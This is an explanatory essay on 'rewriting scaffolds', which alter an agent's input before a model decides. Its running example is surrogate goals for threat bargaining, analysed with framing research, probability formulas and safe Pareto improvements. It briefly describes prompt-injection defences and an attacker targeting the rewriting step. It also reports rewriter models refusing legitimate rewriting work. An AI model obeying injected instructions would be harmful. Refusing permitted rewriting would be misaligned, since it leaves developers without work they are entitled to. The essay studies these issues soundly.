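# Rewriting an AI agent's situation before it decides, as a way to shape its preferences

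## What a rewriting scaffold is

A rewriting scaffold is code around a language model that changes the description of a situation before the model decides what to do about it. Developers can use one to influence the choices of an AI agent, which here means a system in which a language model makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf. The scaffold changes only the text the model reads, without modifying the model itself.

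Suppose a shop owner, Bob, lets an agent handle some of his business, and a competitor tells the agent, "Pay, or I will burn 100 dollars of my own money." Burning the money would not harm Bob, so an agent that considered only his interests would ignore the message. But Bob wants his agent to react exactly as it would to a threat that does hurt him. The scaffold therefore shows the model a different message, "Pay, or I will spend 100 dollars on advertisements against you." The model decides whether to pay, and the scaffold uses its answer as the reply to the original message.

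The case is adapted from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which calls the harmful version the default threat and the harmless, equally costly one the surrogate threat. Bob wants this because a competitor who switches to the surrogate threat can carry it out without hurting him. The paper's scaffold makes up to three model calls.

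The first call goes to the detector, the component that decides whether an input needs rewriting. Its prompt instructs it to check whether the text contains a coercive threat, identify the threat, and check whether it involves literally burning banknotes and whether those notes belong to the person making the threat. The detector ends its response with either "DETECTED" or "MISSING". If it ends with "MISSING", the original text passes through unchanged.

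Otherwise the text goes to the rewriter, the component that produces the changed description. Its instructions are to replace the threat to burn money with a more ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount, and to repeat everything else word for word, including any hint that the threatener is bluffing. The last call goes to the decider, the model that makes the choice. It gets the same prompt it would get without a scaffold. Bob's agent can only pay or not pay, so its answer carries over directly to the original threat. If it could also write to the police about the advertisements, the code would need another step to convert that answer into one that fits the threat to burn money.

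One model can play all three parts if each call has a separate context, containing nothing from earlier calls except what the code passes on. A developer could instead ask the model to detect, translate and answer in one long chain of reasoning, but Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons against this. A model that has just read an explanation of surrogate threats may drift into the style of a game theory text and answer accordingly. It may also be less inclined to pay because its context still includes the fact that nobody will get hurt. There is some evidence for this second concern. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that a censored version of a case did not produce unbiased answers when the uncensored version was still in the conversation.

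### What "preference" means

The claim that the scaffold gives Bob's agent a preference is about the agent's choices, not its inner wants. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" the same way in *AI Revealed Preferences*, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they can set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the one they picked, because a model's account of its preferences may not match what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' terms for this distinction. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases.

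A rewriting scaffold can be designed to give an agent a preference that its decider lacks. Bob's decider may well answer no when asked whether it minds a stranger burning a banknote, even though the agent as a whole keeps paying people who threaten to do it. The preference belongs to the whole system, so outside the scaffold the decider will respond to the original message as it always did.

The intended preference is the pattern of choices across situations that the developer wants the agent to show. Bob wants his agent to give in to burning threats as often as it gives in to equally costly advertising threats, and to behave as before in all other situations. His preference is stated as a frequency because a language model given the same text twice may answer differently. A side effect is a change in behaviour in situations the intervention was not meant to affect, such as Bob's agent starting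 to lecture an artist who burns banknotes on stage.

Let *x* be the description of the situation and *F* the decider, whose weights *θ* are numbers fixed by training. Without a scaffold, the system's output is *F*(*x*; *θ*). Adding a rewriter *R* leaves the weights unchanged but makes the output *F*(*R*(*x*); *θ*) whenever the detector fires. When the detector does not fire, the output is still *F*(*x*; *θ*).

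*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" more broadly, along with "harness", for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions, the code that runs tools and the code that extracts the answer. A rewriting scaffold is a scaffold in which some of that code alters the input. The code is fixed, but if a language model does the rewriting, its output can vary from one run to the next.

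### The operations

Rewriting can affect language models' choices because those choices depend on wording, including wording that ought to make no difference. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. They described the same odds once as a chance of success and once as a chance of no success. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the recommendation switched between yes and no in only 0.63%.

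The mildest form of rewriting is paraphrase, which might turn "You MUST open this link now!" into "The page contains a link." *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, includes a defence of this kind. To remove the commanding tone but keep the facts, the agent's own model rewords each incoming text as "neutral, factual information only" and copies code, file paths and numbers exactly.

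Translation into an analogous case goes further, because it replaces one of the facts. Bob's scaffold does this, and so does a worked example in the prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues gave their rewriter. In that example, an author who threatens to burn 500,000 dollars becomes an author who threatens to leave the publishing house at the same cost. The decider then acts on a statement that is strictly speaking false, which is harmless as long as the false part is exactly the part the developer meant to change.

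Redaction removes information. For example, "She is a Black woman applying for a loan" becomes "They are applying for a loan". Christian and Mazor prepared their test cases this way, changing even the pronouns. Redaction is called blinding when it removes a fact that should not affect the decision. Christian and Mazor also let a model send a redacted version to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer. That is not quite a rewriting scaffold, because the first model had seen the full case and still made the final decision. When they gave the first model a copy's answer to a correctly redacted case, the model mostly deferred to that answer but sometimes overrode it.

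A redacting rewriter can work by rules alone, without a language model. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, does this. It uses an inert placeholder to replace passages in tool results that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed.

Conversion to a canonical form rewrites all equivalent descriptions as one standard description. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, "a 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" both become one sentence that gives both figures. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) gives an example from programming, where "no external libraries", "do not use libraries" and the setting libs=false count as one item. It also notes that people can audit a converter with a fixed vocabulary, but the converter fails on phrasings nobody foresaw, while a language model can handle new phrasings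 but may make things up.

A rewriter can also add detail instead of redacting it. It might turn "Write a birthday message" into "Write a warm, four-line birthday message for a colleague". The risk is that the user never mentioned a colleague, and the decider can't tell the rewriter's guess from the user's own words. Black-Box Prompt Optimization is a similar method, which *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as automatically refining people's prompts to get better behaviour from a fixed model.

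### The two rivals

A developer has two more obvious ways to change an agent's choices than a rewriting scaffold. They can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "treat a threat to burn money like a threat to harm the user", or fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights. In the notation above, an instruction *p* gives *F*(*p*, *x*; *θ*), and fine-tuning gives *F*(*x*; *θ′*) with new weights *θ′*.

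| | Instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Rewriting scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The text around the situation | The decider's weights | The description of the situation |
| Access it needs | Sending text to the model | The weights, or a provider's training service | Sending text to the model |
| Cost per decision | One call with a longer prompt | One call, after a one-off cost for training | One to three calls |
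| What a developer can inspect | The instruction and the answer | The training examples and the answer | The detector's verdict, the rewritten text and the answer |

An instruction is the easiest of the three to try, but the decider still reads the original wording and has to correct for it. Zhang and colleagues tested both remedies on three models. With no remedy, the two ways of stating the odds led to different recommendations in 34.20% of comparisons. An instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced this to 22.83%, and the canonical form reduced it to 6.68%. The same models gave different recommendations 7.12% of the time when they got an identical prompt twice, so the canonical form removed more or less all of the wording's effect.

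That comparison makes rewriting look a little better than it is, because only one sentence needed converting and its form was known in advance, so the rewriter had few chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

*Framing Matters* (2026) presents a harder case. It kept the facts of a story fixed while varying how vividly the story was told, what period it covered and which values the telling reflected. Decisions flipped 28.6% of the time on average, and simple fixes in the prompt made the problem worse. This is evidence against relying on instructions, but it doesn't clearly support rewriting, because vividness, unlike a probability, has no standard form. The paper proposes adjusting the model's internal activations, which requires far more access than most developers have.

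Access is also the main practical obstacle to fine-tuning. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) observed that most leading models could be reached only through an interface that takes text and returns text, which rules out any method that needs the weights. Some companies will train a model on a customer's behalf, but OpenAI is phasing this out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Sawers (2026), on the blog of the software company Tessl, links the change to newer models having less need of fine-tuning.

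Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere, mostly for other kinds of model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced hosted training for two models with public weights, qwen3-32b and gpt-oss-20b. The list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes Amazon's own Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A developer who wants the strongest available model as the decider will often be unable to change its weights.

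Fine-tuning can do things that rewriting cannot. Hebbar and colleagues let an automated system improve an agent that sorts Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Changing only the scaffold raised accuracy to 50.0%, where it stalled, and training the weights as well raised it to 70.1%. The result bears only indirectly on Bob's problem, because their scaffold changes were not input rewriting and they measured accuracy rather than preference. Still, it seems right that a new description can bring out a choice the decider would already make in some other situation, but cannot supply knowledge or skill the decider lacks.

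The scaffold usually takes the most compute to run. Bob's scaffold makes two model calls for an ordinary message and three for a burning threat, and its detector and rewriter prompts are long because they include worked examples. A scaffold that rewrites everything can drop the detector and make two calls, and one that rewrites by rules, like *SPILLWAY*, adds no model call for the rewriting. *PISanitizer* (2025), which strips hidden instructions out of long documents, explicitly aims to clean the text with little compute compared with generating the answer.

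The extra calls produce a record of intermediate steps in plain language. If Bob's agent pays when it should not have, he can check whether the detector fired and what the rewriter wrote, then fix the faulty component. While developing their prompts, Oesterheld and colleagues similarly read the models' reasoning, noticed that some models took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it, and reworded the prompts to rule that out.

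Their fine-tuned models were harder to interpret. In two training variants, the target answers never mentioned surrogate threats, so training did not teach the models to explain in their written reasoning why a burning threat deserved a response. When training on one-word answers gave invalid results, the researchers could not find out why, because OpenAI disclosed too little about how its training service worked.

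This approach is legible, but it depends on the rewriter. The rewriter may refuse to produce the new text, which is a concern with recent models. AWS warns customers on its *Claude Fable 5.1* page that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. The rewriter may also lose information the decider needs, as when models in Christian and Mazor's experiments passed on the censored scenario without the question. An attacker can also target the rewriting step, which reads the hostile text before the decider does. Presumably for this reason, the detector prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues used contains the words "disregarding any other instructions".

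## Theory: what rewriting can guarantee and what it cannot

Because the outputs of both the rewriter and the decider can vary between runs, the behaviour of a rewriting scaffold is a matter of probabilities. Let *π*(*y* | *x*) be the chance that the decider gives answer *y* after reading text *x*, and let *ρ*(*x′* | *x*) be the chance that the rewriter turns *x* into *x′*. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, study rewriters placed in front of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. They write the chance that the two components together answer *y* as

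P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *ρ*(*x′* | *x*) × *π*(*y* | *x′*),

where the sum runs over every possible rewrite *x′*. Suppose Bob's rewriter turns a burning threat into an advertising threat eight times out of ten, and into a vague threat to "take action" the other two times. If the decider pays 60% of the time after the first text and 30% after the second, Bob's agent pays 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. A detector fits into the same formula, because when it does not fire the "rewrite" is simply the original text.

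The formula holds only if the decider reads *x′* and nothing else about *x*, which is the mathematical reason to rewrite and decide in separate contexts. If the original message is still in the decider's context, the second factor becomes *π*(*y* | *x*, *x′*), and the results below no longer follow.

### Equal treatment

If the rewriter turns two situations into the same text, the system gives both the same distribution of answers. The original situation appears only in the first factor, so when that factor is the same for *x*₁ and *x*₂, the two sums match term by term. This holds for any decider, so a developer could swap in a newer model and the system would still treat the two situations the same, though its answer might change. Oesterheld and colleagues claim this guarantee for their scaffold, provided detection and translation are perfect.

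The guarantee also has an approximate version. If the rewriter's output distributions for two situations share 95% of their probability, the agent's chance of giving any particular answer can differ between the two situations by at most 5 percentage points.

The exact guarantee holds only when the text is identical, though. Bob's rewriter words the advertising threat differently from a competitor making a real one, so the agent may respond differently even if the two mean exactly the same thing. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, reports that leading models often respond differently to inputs that differ only in phrasing, length or irrelevant details about the user. To get the exact guarantee, Bob would have to send real advertising threats through the rewriter too, and have it convert both kinds to one canonical form. That would change how his agent handles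 ordinary threats, which he wanted to avoid.

Image recognition provides a cleaner test. In *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*, Panigrahi and Mondal (2024) used a small network to rotate each photograph to a standard orientation before passing it to Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines the objects in a photograph. They did not change Mask R-CNN. Without the rotation step, its precision score was 48.19 on the original photographs and averaged only 29.34 across the four right-angle rotations. With the step, both scores were 48.01, and running time increased by about 7%.

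Language has no short list of changes to undo, as there can be with rotated images. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) defines canonicalisation as mapping every equivalent version of an input to the same output, which must itself be one of those versions. It notes that if a rule scores the candidates and keeps the best, several can tie for the top score, and equivalent inputs may then get different outputs. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) adds that learned canonicalisers are generally discontinuous and can be unreliable in boundary cases. For a text rewriter, this would mean that a trivial change of wording could produce a different standard form, which could change the agent's choice.

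### Description invariance

A canonical form makes a machine's choice depend on the available options and not on how someone describes them. Decision theorists have long required the same of people. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) called this requirement "extensionality", a term from logic. For example, if all prices and a consumer's income double, the consumer can afford exactly the same goods as before, so economists assume that the purchases stay the same.

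In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call this principle invariance and show that people violate it. In one example, respondents chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 live through radiation therapy, but only 22 are alive after five years. When respondents read these figures as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they read them as death rates. Arrow reports that physicians shifted too, with the share choosing surgery dropping from 84% to 50% when the figures were given as death rates.

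A rewriting scaffold uses a remedy described by Tversky and Kahneman, who argue that invariance would hold if people converted every version of a problem into one canonical representation before evaluating it, but that people do not do this spontaneously. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, identified only one other way to guarantee invariance, which is to judge options by their actuarial value, such as the expected number of lives saved. They considered this inadequate for financial choices and inapplicable to outcomes with no objective measure. They concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". Invariance is much more feasible for software because code can apply the conversion every time.

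But someone still has to choose the canonical form. If a decider reacts to the cancer figures as the respondents did, it will recommend radiation 18% of the time when the rewriter states everything as survival, and 44% of the time when it states everything as deaths. Both systems are consistent, but the developer's choice of form partly determines the answer. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same difficulty in public health, where an adviser could count all deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the one disease under study. The converter that Zhang and colleagues tested avoided the problem by giving both probabilities, but that works only when there are few enough alternative descriptions to present together.

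A rewriter that handles one message at a time also misses problems that span several. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better in either case. When the researchers presented the combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one. A rewriter could produce that combined description only if it saw both decisions.

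Bob's problem is different from all of these because a threat to burn money and a threat to buy advertisements have different consequences for him, so they are not two descriptions of one situation. Decision theory does not require his agent to treat them alike, but Bob wants it to, and the rewriter imposes that equivalence.

### The reach of a frozen decider

The composition formula also limits how far a rewriter can shift the system's choices. The system's probabilities are a weighted average of the decider's probabilities after each text the rewriter could send, so Bob's agent cannot pay more often than the decider does after the most persuasive of those texts. If no text gets the decider to pay more than 30% of the time, no rewriter can get Bob's agent to pay 60% of the time.

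This limit is loose when the rewriter may write anything. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short strings that make a frozen model produce a chosen next token (a word or piece of a word). With strings of at most ten tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage, and at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 most likely tokens. A rewriter with that much freedom can write "Answer yes", but then the decider is only repeating the rewriter's decision.

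Getting the decider to choose an option with a particular frequency is harder. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) searched for prompts that make small models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B, reproduce a chosen set of probabilities for the next token. Nearly certain and nearly uniform distributions were easier to reproduce than moderately uncertain ones. The targets covered the whole vocabulary, so the result does not transfer directly to a choice between paying and refusing. Unlike a single prompt, a rewriter can also choose between texts at random. If the decider pays 90% of the time after one text and 10% after another, a rewriter that sends the first text with probability 0.625, and the second otherwise, gets an overall rate of 60%.

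There are stricter results for the rival method of adding one fixed instruction. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a single prompt placed before every question in a task. They proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can reach every possible set of answers through such a prompt if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answers' length. They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. The first result does not apply to a rewriter, which can produce a different text for each input. The difficulty of the search partly carries over, because deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete even for a single question.

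The limit is much tighter when the rewriter must preserve meaning. It can then choose only among texts equivalent to the original, and the decider's most and least favourable responses to those texts set the range. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, provide a way to estimate that range. They had a language model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases that failed either of two meaning checks, and gave the rest to 13 models with random sampling turned off. In the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets received conflicting results.

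The range was narrower for stronger models on tasks they could do well. GPT-4.1 was right on some paraphrases and wrong on others in 30% of the sets from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but in only 8% of those from the mathematics test MATH-500. In the other 92% of the MATH-500 sets, none of the paraphrases changed whether it was right, although some untried wording might have. Random rewording also lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 94.0% in the original wording to 89.7% across the different wordings.

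These questions had correct answers, so they are an imperfect guide to preferences, though Zhang and colleagues also saw few switches between yes and no. An honest paraphrase of a threat to burn Bob still makes clear that the fire will not hurt him, and a decider that ignores harmless threats will probably ignore this one however it is worded. Bob's rewriter therefore has to change the fact that the fire is harmless, whereas fine-tuning does not. Trivedi and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the best rewriter can fall short of fine-tuning.

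### How errors add up

In practice, detectors miss some cases and rewriters make mistakes. The effect of these errors is easy to calculate if the scaffold lets a refused input through unchanged. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Chance that the detector notices a burning threat | 0.95 |
| *r* | Chance that the rewriter refuses | 0 or 0.45 |
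| *q* | Chance that a completed rewrite is faithful | 0.95 |
| *p*₀ | Chance of giving in after a faithful rewrite | 0.60 |
| *p*ₘ | Chance of giving in after a bad rewrite | 0.30 |
| *p*ᵣ | Chance of giving in with no rewrite | 0.10 |

The decider reads a rewritten threat only if the detector fires and the rewriter cooperates, which happens with probability *d*(1 − *r*). In all other cases it reads the original. The overall chance of giving in is therefore

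P = *d*(1 − *r*)[*q* *p*₀ + (1 − *q*) *p*ₘ] + [1 − *d*(1 − *r*)] *p*ᵣ.

With no refusals, P is 0.56, close to Bob's target of 0.60. With a refusal rate of 0.45, P falls to 0.35, which is 25 points below the target. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from threats that reach the decider without being rewritten, and bad rewrites account for less than one point. On these numbers, a clumsy rewrite is better than none, since the decider then pays 30% of the time instead of 10%.

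The refusal rate depends heavily on the material. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) had a model paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions, and the model refused 31, or about 0.06%. Refusals can be much more common when the material contains threats. The value of 0.45 is close to the share of scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues lost to translation refusals with GPT-3.5, though they excluded those scenarios instead of passing them through.

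If the rewriter refuses, a developer can ask it to try again. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would reduce a refusal rate from 0.45 to 0.09 and raise P to 0.52. But a model that has refused a text once is probably more likely than average to refuse it again. The scaffold could also stop and ask Bob, which takes up his time but prevents the threat from reaching the agent unrewritten.

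P is an average, so it can hide a gap in the intended preference. Suppose the rewriter accepts all mild threats, which make up 55% of the total, and refuses all violent ones. P is still 0.35, but Bob's agent now gives in to 56% of mild threats and only 10% of violent ones. A competitor who wanted to exploit the scaffold would care much more about those two rates than their average.

The same arithmetic covers false detections. Let *f* be the chance that the detector fires on an ordinary message, *s* the chance that the rewriter then refuses, *a* the chance of some choice without rewriting, and *b* its chance after an unnecessary rewrite. The choice then has probability

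*f*(1 − *s*)*b* + [1 − *f*(1 − *s*)]*a*,

so the side effect is *f*(1 − *s*)(*b* − *a*). If *f* is 0.02, *s* is 0, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.60, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Here a refusal helps, because a rewriter that finds no threat to translate leaves the message alone.

Even a small false-detection rate matters when real threats are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 messages contain a burning threat, the detector flags 95 of them along with 1,998 ordinary messages, so about 95% of the messages it sends to the rewriter don't need rewriting. A scaffold without a detector rewrites every message, so *f* is 1 and the developer has to rely entirely on unnecessary rewrites being harmless.

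### Lost information

Equal treatment has a cost, because a decider that cannot distinguish two situations will fail to do so even when it should. Information theory states this precisely. Let *A* be some fact about the situation, *X* the original text, *X′* the rewritten text and *Y* the decision. The mutual information I(*A*; *Y*) measures how much someone could learn about *A* from knowing *Y*, and it is zero when the two are independent. If the decider works from *X′* alone, the data processing inequality gives

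I(*A*; *Y*) ≤ I(*A*; *X′*) ≤ I(*A*; *X*).

The decision therefore cannot carry more information about a fact than the rewritten text does. If the text contains no information about an applicant's race, the loan decision is independent of race, even if the decider is prejudiced. The inequality also applies to facts that should affect the decision. If Bob's rewriter drops the sentence "He has made this threat twice before and never carried it out", no decider, however capable, can take the earlier bluffs into account.

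The task determines whether a fact is a source of bias or a legitimate reason. A patient's sex may be irrelevant to a complaint about a bill but essential to choosing a drug, so a rule that always removes it will sometimes be wrong. *Position* makes the same distinction for training, where the aim is for a model to ignore a user's background only when it is irrelevant to the task.

Removing the explicit mention of a fact often leaves a proxy for it in the text. A loan application may no longer state the applicant's race but still give a first name, a postcode and a church, from which a language model can make a good guess. Two applications that differ only in the deleted word will still get equal treatment, but the bias can come back if they also differ in the name. Some proxies, such as income, are also relevant to the loan decision, and deleting them would make it worse.

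The rewriter can create a proxy itself. If it changes "she" to "they" but leaves "he" unchanged, "they" becomes a reliable sign that the applicant is a woman. Rewriting all applications in the same way avoids this. The applicant's gender can also reach the decider another way, for instance through a tool that opens the original application, and then the inequality no longer applies to the rewritten text alone.

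Rewriting can still help, because the inequality limits how much information a text contains but not how easily a model can use it. For example, the canonical sentence that Zhang and colleagues used added no information but made advice far more consistent.

### Translating the answer back

Bob's agent can send a yes or no back to the competitor as is, but a free-text reply has to be converted first. A competitor who never mentioned advertisements will be confused by the reply "Please don't run those advertisements" and may work out that there is a rewriter.

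The image models face the same problem. When a model only has to name the object in a photograph, the name is correct whichever way up the photograph was. When it has to outline the object, the outline must go back to the original orientation. Panigrahi and Mondal write the whole procedure as

*f*(*x*) = *c′*(*x*) *p*(*c*(*x*)⁻¹ *x*),

where *c*(*x*)⁻¹ turns the photograph upright, *p* is the unchanged model and *c′*(*x*) turns its output back. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) builds functions in the same way and stresses that the last step must explicitly undo the first.

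Some text rewriting is just as easy to undo. If the rewriter replaces an applicant's name with "Applicant 1", the code can record the substitution and restore the name in the reply. But translation between threats has no exact inverse. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a target answers negative advertisements with a positive campaign. The corresponding response to burnt money is unclear, since there is no damage to repair. They also describe a default threat that draws in a third party whom the surrogate threat would leave unaffected. In such cases a developer cannot easily specify the intended preference, let alone check whether the agent has it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent with each kind of threat.

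Back-translation can also fail. If detection, rewriting and back-translation each succeed 95% of the time, all three succeed only 86% of the time. A language model doing the back-translation will also usually need to read the original message, which contains the information that the scaffold kept from the decider. It might see that nobody will get hurt and weaken a promise to pay into an offer to talk. The guarantee of equal treatment covers the decider's answer, but it covers the final reply only if the back-translator leaves the decision unchanged. One way to ensure that is to have ordinary code carry out the payment or refusal and let the model write only the accompanying message.

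## Experiment: making an agent treat two kinds of threat alike

Bob wants his agent to treat burnt banknotes as a harm so that it has a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is worthless to Bob himself but gives other people something harmless to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published it a year later and coined the term.

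In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares more about staying alive, which makes her vulnerable to death threats. She makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still hand over her money, so extortion can still be profitable. But if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the extortionist makes the sphere instead of killing her.

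### Why the two reactions have to match

The competitor chooses which threat to make, so Bob's agent has to make the burning threat at least as attractive to the competitor as the advertising threat. In an example with invented numbers, the competitor demands 300 dollars, either threat costs 100 dollars to carry out, and the advertisements would do Bob 500 dollars of damage. The agent pays 60% of the time when it faces the advertising threat, and the competitor always carries out its threat if the agent refuses to pay. The competitor's expected gain from the advertising threat is then 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = 140 dollars, and Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = 380 dollars. The table shows what happens in this example for three different reactions to the burning threat.

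| Chance that the agent pays a burning threat | Competitor's expected gain from burning threat | Threat the competitor prefers | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | Advertising | 380 |
| 60% | 140 | Indifferent | 180 with burning, 380 with advertising |
| 80% | 220 | Burning | 240 |

At 40%, the competitor stays with advertisements and Bob gains nothing. At 80%, Bob is better off than originally, but threatening him becomes 80 dollars more profitable, which may attract people who would otherwise have left him alone. At 60%, the competitor earns exactly what they would have earned anyway, and Bob avoids the damage.

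Baumann calls the 60% case threatener-neutral and argues that a surrogate goal should come as close to it as possible. A change that makes threats less profitable gives extortionists a reason to punish it by harming what the target really cares about. Committing an agent never to give in has this drawback. Buying the competitor off in advance avoids it, but to know how much to offer, Bob would have to estimate how the bargaining would have gone.

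An indifferent competitor could still choose advertisements, so in practice Bob needs to give competitors a slight reason to prefer burning threats. His agent could give in slightly more often to burning threats or slightly less often to advertising threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the second option changes how the agent handles ordinary threats, which could be a mistake if a competitor has never heard of surrogate goals. They tested exact matching, partly because they expected it to be harder to implement than the alternatives.

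### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if that result is certain even if nobody can predict how the bargaining will go.

The main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil. Each country sends a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war and each get −3. If one demands it and the other holds back, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each. Coming without an army is always the worse choice, because an armed rival would invade.

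Now suppose each country, provided the other does the same, tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives face the same choice with the same payoffs as before, so they should choose the same way. But if they clash, nobody fights, and each country actually gets 1.

Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game that the representatives play under their new instructions, Π(Γ) the outcome they reach in a game, and *u* the payoffs to the countries themselves. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

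*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ))

with certainty, for every player. Bob's plan resembles what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral safe Pareto improvement, in which only one player changes the instructions to a representative and everyone else plays as usual.

The certainty is valuable because people often disagree about what would happen without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement, and both have a reason to claim this expectation even if they don't hold it. With a safe Pareto improvement, they don't have to agree on what would happen in the original game. Whatever result each player expects there, they should expect the corresponding result in the new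 game, and that result is better for everybody.

This reasoning assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context and labels can affect how people play, which would undermine the second assumption.

Language models fit that assumption poorly because their answers shift easily with wording. Bob's decider violates it, since it has good reason to ignore a stranger burning their own money. A rewriting scaffold doesn't need the assumption, because it shows the decider the burning threat labeled as the advertising threat. Fine-tuning has to teach the model to disregard the label.

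### Obstacles outside the agent

Even an agent that matches its reactions perfectly may fail to attract burning threats. One reason, which Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the competitor may know things about their own costs that Bob does not. Suppose the competitor's cousin owns a print shop and can produce 100 dollars' worth of advertisements for 40 dollars. In the example above, the advertising threat is then worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 40 = 164 dollars to the competitor, more than the 140 they would expect from the burning threat. Bob's agent would have to pay burning threats 66% of the time to make up the difference.

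Bob can allow a margin for such surprises, but he doesn't know how large it should be, and each extra percentage point costs him 3 dollars per threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem quantitatively. The hidden costs can include damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties. These costs may well favour Bob. A smear campaign can embarrass the competitor in a way that a small bonfire does not, so matching on money alone might make burning the better option for the competitor. It would also make threatening Bob more attractive overall than before.

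The competitor could also make both threats at once. Baumann's 2017 post suggests choosing a surrogate goal with no limit on how much it can be damaged, so that someone who wants to make a stronger threat can enlarge the harmless one instead of adding a harmful one. Burning money meets this condition better than a single platinum sphere does.

Other people's interests further complicate the choice. If the woman in Baumann's example has relatives who also want her to live, an extortionist might prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while threatening to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her. Baumann suggests that people with related goals should have correspondingly related surrogate goals, but considers this difficult to coordinate.

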